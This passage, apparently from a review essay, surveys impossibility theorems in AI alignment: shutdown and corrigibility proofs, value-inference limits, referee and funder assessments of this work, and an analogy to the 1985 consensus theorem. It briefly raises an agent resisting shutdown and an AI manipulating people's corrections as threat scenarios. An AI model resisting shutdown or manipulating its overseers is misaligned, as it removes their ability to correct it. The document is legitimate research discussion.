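Several papers responded to an impossibility theorem by giving up one of its conditions or narrowing the systems they considered. Thornley asked what would happen if an agent violated each condition of the three shutdown theorems, then proposed giving up completeness. Demski and colleagues dropped the requirement that an agent act only on proof. Melo and colleagues accepted the halting theorem and considered only systems that are sure to halt.

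Researchers can name the condition a method violates even if the theorem didn't guide the method's design. Developers were already using RLHF, which violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, when Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to it in 2023. They hadn't chosen the method to escape the theorem, but the theorem helped researchers describe its faults, such as its sensitivity to near-copies of an answer.

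For years, few impossibility theorems were published on the shutdown problem. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a forum post about the reasons for MIRI's pessimism, argued that a mature field would have about twenty papers like *Corrigibility*, each weakening the assumptions in a different setting, proving an impossibility theorem and working out the ways around it. The commenter guessed that this hadn't happened partly because such theorems might seem arbitrary and reveal little about the real world. Thornley, Neth, and Garber and colleagues had written papers of roughly this kind by then, but far fewer than twenty.

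### Three referees in 2018

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on inferring values and published reports from three anonymous referees, who judged the paper by different standards.

One referee doubted that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper would have much impact, because it offered few solutions. The referee thought researchers already knew that behaviour leaves the reward function ambiguous, and that existing methods performed well enough without recovering the true one. The point about existing methods is fair for a robot that copies a skilled driver, but weaker for an assistant that must act on someone's values in new situations. The referee also complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

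Another referee rated the paper's quality, originality and significance as excellent. A few recent papers had begun to model systematic human errors, such as false beliefs and preferences that change over time, and this referee saw the theorems as a theoretical reason to do more of that work.

The remaining referee thought the simplicity argument was important but the no-free-lunch theorem was unoriginal, because it was in essence the 2017 result of Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards, with the planner in place of the corruption. The simplicity argument was new, but the referee wanted more support for it, because its results hold only up to a constant number of bits and the paper put no limit on that constant. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so with a large constant, an enormous number of other pairs could be simpler than the degenerate ones. After reading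 the authors' response, the referee found the case for the reasonable pair's complexity convincing and raised the paper's score, but still advised putting less emphasis on the no-free-lunch theorem.

The complaint that a theorem restates what people already knew could apply to other results. Mishra relied on theorems from 1951 and 1970, and the proofs about safety checkers reuse an argument from the 1930s. A restatement can still be useful to people who hadn't noticed that the old result applied to their problem, so its value depends on what they expected. A critic made this point about Armstrong's result in an online debate. The critic had never expected simplicity to be enough to recover a person's values, but said the result would seem big to someone who had thought of simplicity as the obvious way to do it.

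Armstrong replied that he wanted to get around the impossibility result and make inverse reinforcement learning work. He planned to do this through his research agenda on partial preferences. This is the clearest case of a theorem changing the course of someone's research, because the agenda supplies the kind of normative assumption that the theorem had shown was necessary.

### What a funder credited

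MIRI, which did much of the early work on shutdown and on Löb's theorem, had a more thorough review. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, assessed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. It consulted four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. A staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

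The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". According to the foundation's summary, its advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This doubt has become more relevant now that the leading AI systems come from deep learning. The foundation did credit MIRI with an important role in publicising and sharpening the problem of aligning AI with human values.

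Most of the five results were attempts to construct something despite known limits on proof and computation, and none was an impossibility theorem, so the reviews show only indirectly how experts valued the limits themselves. The best evidence concerns a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. They wrote software for a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, so that a system could reason about later versions of itself that also check proofs. Each version uses up one assumption that a certain kind of extremely large set exists, so the chain of trust can be as long as the user likes but must be finite.

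In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer called this work "an important milestone" and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. Two of the foundation's advisers respected the work but doubted that the obstacle mattered. One thought that a system that judged its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use would probably never encounter it. The other expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb, and saw easier ways around the obstacle for any that did rely on proofs, such as settling for a fixed number of generations or improving only some of the agent's parts.

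In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) answered that MIRI had tried dividing an agent into parts and found it didn't help. Soares agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not run on logic, but argued that if a method doesn't work, rules of thumb that approximate it probably won't work well either. MIRI was studying the obstacle as a symptom of a wider gap in the theory of reasoning. Neither side disputed Löb's theorem. Soares thought the two sides mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

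In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of logical induction. The foundation's advisers remained sceptical on balance. Logical induction, which changed the funder's mind, is a positive result rather than an impossibility theorem. It had been one of the five results in 2016, but MIRI hadn't written it up yet and no outside reviewer had assessed it.

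Open Philanthropy later gave $75,000 for a contest on how to design or train AI systems to avoid the shutdown problem. The contest also covered a second problem, and the organisers received 118 entries and awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The funding suggests that Open Philanthropy took the shutdown problem seriously, but it isn't a judgement on the proofs.

### Credit for stating the problem

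Some researchers value the early work on shutdown more for its questions than for its proofs. Before the 2016 review, Yudkowsky described what MIRI counted as progress in an email that Soares reprinted. Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's utility indifference "completely failed to work" but was still a large advance on joking about how dangerous it might be to hold an AI's off switch. He argued that a student who has seen why the idea fails won't repeat the mistake and can start trying to fix the idea. He expected usable solutions to come much later and to have very simple cores, and he thought a complicated proof was more likely to mean that researchers were still confused.

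Holtman, who has also written about corrigibility, similarly considers the list of criteria the main contribution of the 2015 paper and describes the rest as a failed attempt to design an agent that meets them.

MIRI's own account appears in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but "nobody came up with a really good idea". MIRI's researchers still think they learned something about the problem and about how hard it is to explain to grantmakers and journal editors. Many people saw the simple mathematics and assumed that MIRI expected AI itself to be simple and mathematical. The researchers also partly regret using shutdown as the example of the underlying question, which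 was how an AI could let people's later answers change its preferences without manipulating those answers or removing the machinery that responds to them.

They also take difficulties in toy models as a sign of similar difficulties in real life, and they argue that the real world's extra complications don't make the problem easier. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a draft of the supplement gave the intuitions from this research as the real reason MIRI was so confident that the problem is hard.

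MIRI turned to highly theoretical research in 2013, added a machine-learning agenda in 2016, spent 2017 to 2020 mainly on more engineering-heavy research, and later made policy and communications its priority. The failed designs probably contributed to the last change by making MIRI more pessimistic, but the evidence is MIRI's recollection about a decade later. According to the supplement, people have put far less effort into this problem than into string theory, so a failure to find a solution is weak evidence that none exists.

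Several commenters on the post objected that *Corrigibility* considers only expected-utility maximisers. They argued that people, companies and language models often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the paper is a poor guide to how hard it is to make other agents corrigible. One commenter compared MIRI's inference to arguing from the VC dimension, a classic measure of a model's flexibility, that neural networks could never work because they would overfit their training data. A defender replied that the axioms are the best available theory of rational agents, and that nobody throws out the predictions of Newton's theory of gravity because it has gaps. The response was that physicists know when Newton's theory fails, whereas nobody has a comparable rule for when the axioms fail.

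Real-world complications probably also help sometimes. Chan and colleagues found that people's systematic mistakes, which simple models leave out, can make their values easier to infer. Distributed computing has a better-known example.

### The consensus theorem of 1985

Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that computers with no common timing can't be guaranteed to reach agreement if even one of them might crash. This is because a computer waiting for a message can't tell whether the sender has crashed or is only slow. If the others keep waiting, they may never decide, but if they go ahead, they may decide without a message that mattered. The proof shows that an unlucky order of deliveries can keep them undecided for ever.

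The 1985 paper already included one way around its impossibility result, a protocol that works if a majority of the computers are running and none of them crashes after the start. In 1988 Lynch, Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer found a more practical one. They assumed partial synchrony, where message delays have an upper limit, but the limit is unknown or applies only after some unknown moment. If fewer than half of the computers crash, their protocol reaches a decision once the network stabilizes. It never lets two computers decide differently, however late the messages are.

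In the 1990s Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg described the missing information as a failure detector, a component on each computer that guesses which of the others have crashed. The guesses can be wrong for a long time. If most of the computers keep running, they can reach agreement as long as the detectors meet two conditions. For each crashed computer, at least one running computer must eventually suspect it permanently, and there must be at least one running computer that all the others eventually stop suspecting. With Vassos Hadzilacos, Chandra and Toueg proved that no weaker detector is enough.

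The theorem was productive because it showed that the difficulty comes from one missing piece of information, whether an unresponsive computer has crashed. In real networks, engineers can usually estimate this well by measuring how long messages normally take. When the estimate is wrong, protocols that rely on it take longer to decide but don't produce conflicting decisions.

The ways around the alignment theorems are seldom as safe as a consensus protocol. An assistant that relies on a wrong assumption about what someone values may confidently do the wrong thing, and the person's behaviour may not reveal the error. If training fails to give an agent the preferential gaps Thornley wants, the agent may resist shutdown. The output filter of Melo and colleagues is more like a consensus protocol, because it replaces a bad output from the model with a fallback answer, provided that the judge function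 is correct.

### Theorems as specifications for design

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, lists the 1985 proof as a precedent for treating impossibility theorems as design specifications. Guo's definition has three requirements:

- A designer can calculate where the impossibility begins from known features of the system.
- Going past that point lowers a defined measure of performance by a known amount.
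- The result gives the designer a rule for what to do instead.

One of Guo's examples is sorting. Any method that sorts n items by comparing them two at a time needs on the order of n log n comparisons, so a programmer who wants something faster should look for a method that doesn't compare items, such as sorting numbers by their digits. In another example, about learning from people's preferences, Guo proves that the amount of data needed jumps sharply once those preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model by more than a certain amount. The rule is to check the model's fit first and switch to another training method if the departure is too large.

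Guo names three ways this approach could fail. There might be no definition that excludes trivial negative results and still covers the intended ones. The further examples might be mere rules of thumb. Or combining two specifications might give no stronger guarantee than the two give separately. Guo reports that the approach passed in four areas of AI, though Guo both designed the tests and judged the results. The evidence on combinations is the weakest. Of the six possible pairings between areas, Guo proved a result for one, ran into an obstacle with another and left four open.

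The alignment theorems meet this definition to varying degrees. The work of Gölz and colleagues comes close, because developers could estimate how reliably people choose what they value more and use that estimate to calculate the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann also quantify the possible loss, but a designer can't use their theorem to work out which normative assumptions to add.

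Even the 1985 theorem gave engineers little to build at first. Most of the practical guidance came three years later, from work on partial synchrony. A theorem that initially fails Guo's test may therefore pass once other researchers find a good replacement for one of its conditions.

### Theorems as reasons to stop

An impossibility theorem can also be a reason to give up a goal. In an online discussion of research strategy, one writer argued that AI safety researchers tend to assume alignment is solvable, and that at least a few of them should try to prove it isn't. The writer compared the situation to the period before Gödel, when leading mathematicians were looking for a complete and consistent foundation for mathematics. A proof that alignment is impossible would be valuable because people could work on something else instead. Another participant replied that nobody has such a proof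 against the research approaches under discussion.

Großmann argues that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient, but doesn't want alignment research to stop. Großmann mainly criticizes the idea that alignment is a problem to solve once and for all, and attributes it to MIRI, which wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved it. Großmann is similarly pessimistic but opposes waiting for a final solution, because it may never come and waiting could delay measures that people already need, such as making institutions more resilient.

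The impossibility theorems support only part of this case. Großmann cites Eckersley, as well as Ge and colleagues, to argue that human values don't define a single target, and uses the hardness results to argue that alignment isn't solvable. The claim that alignment wouldn't be sufficient depends instead on how systems interact with society. For example, if software sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, and the new records lead the software to send still more police.

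Since those results rule out only a general guarantee, they leave open whether near-perfect alignment would be good enough. Großmann argues that rare failures add up. If people use a system a hundred million times a day and it fails once in a million uses, it fails about a hundred times a day. This is a good reason to prepare for failures, but it doesn't depend on the impossibility theorems.
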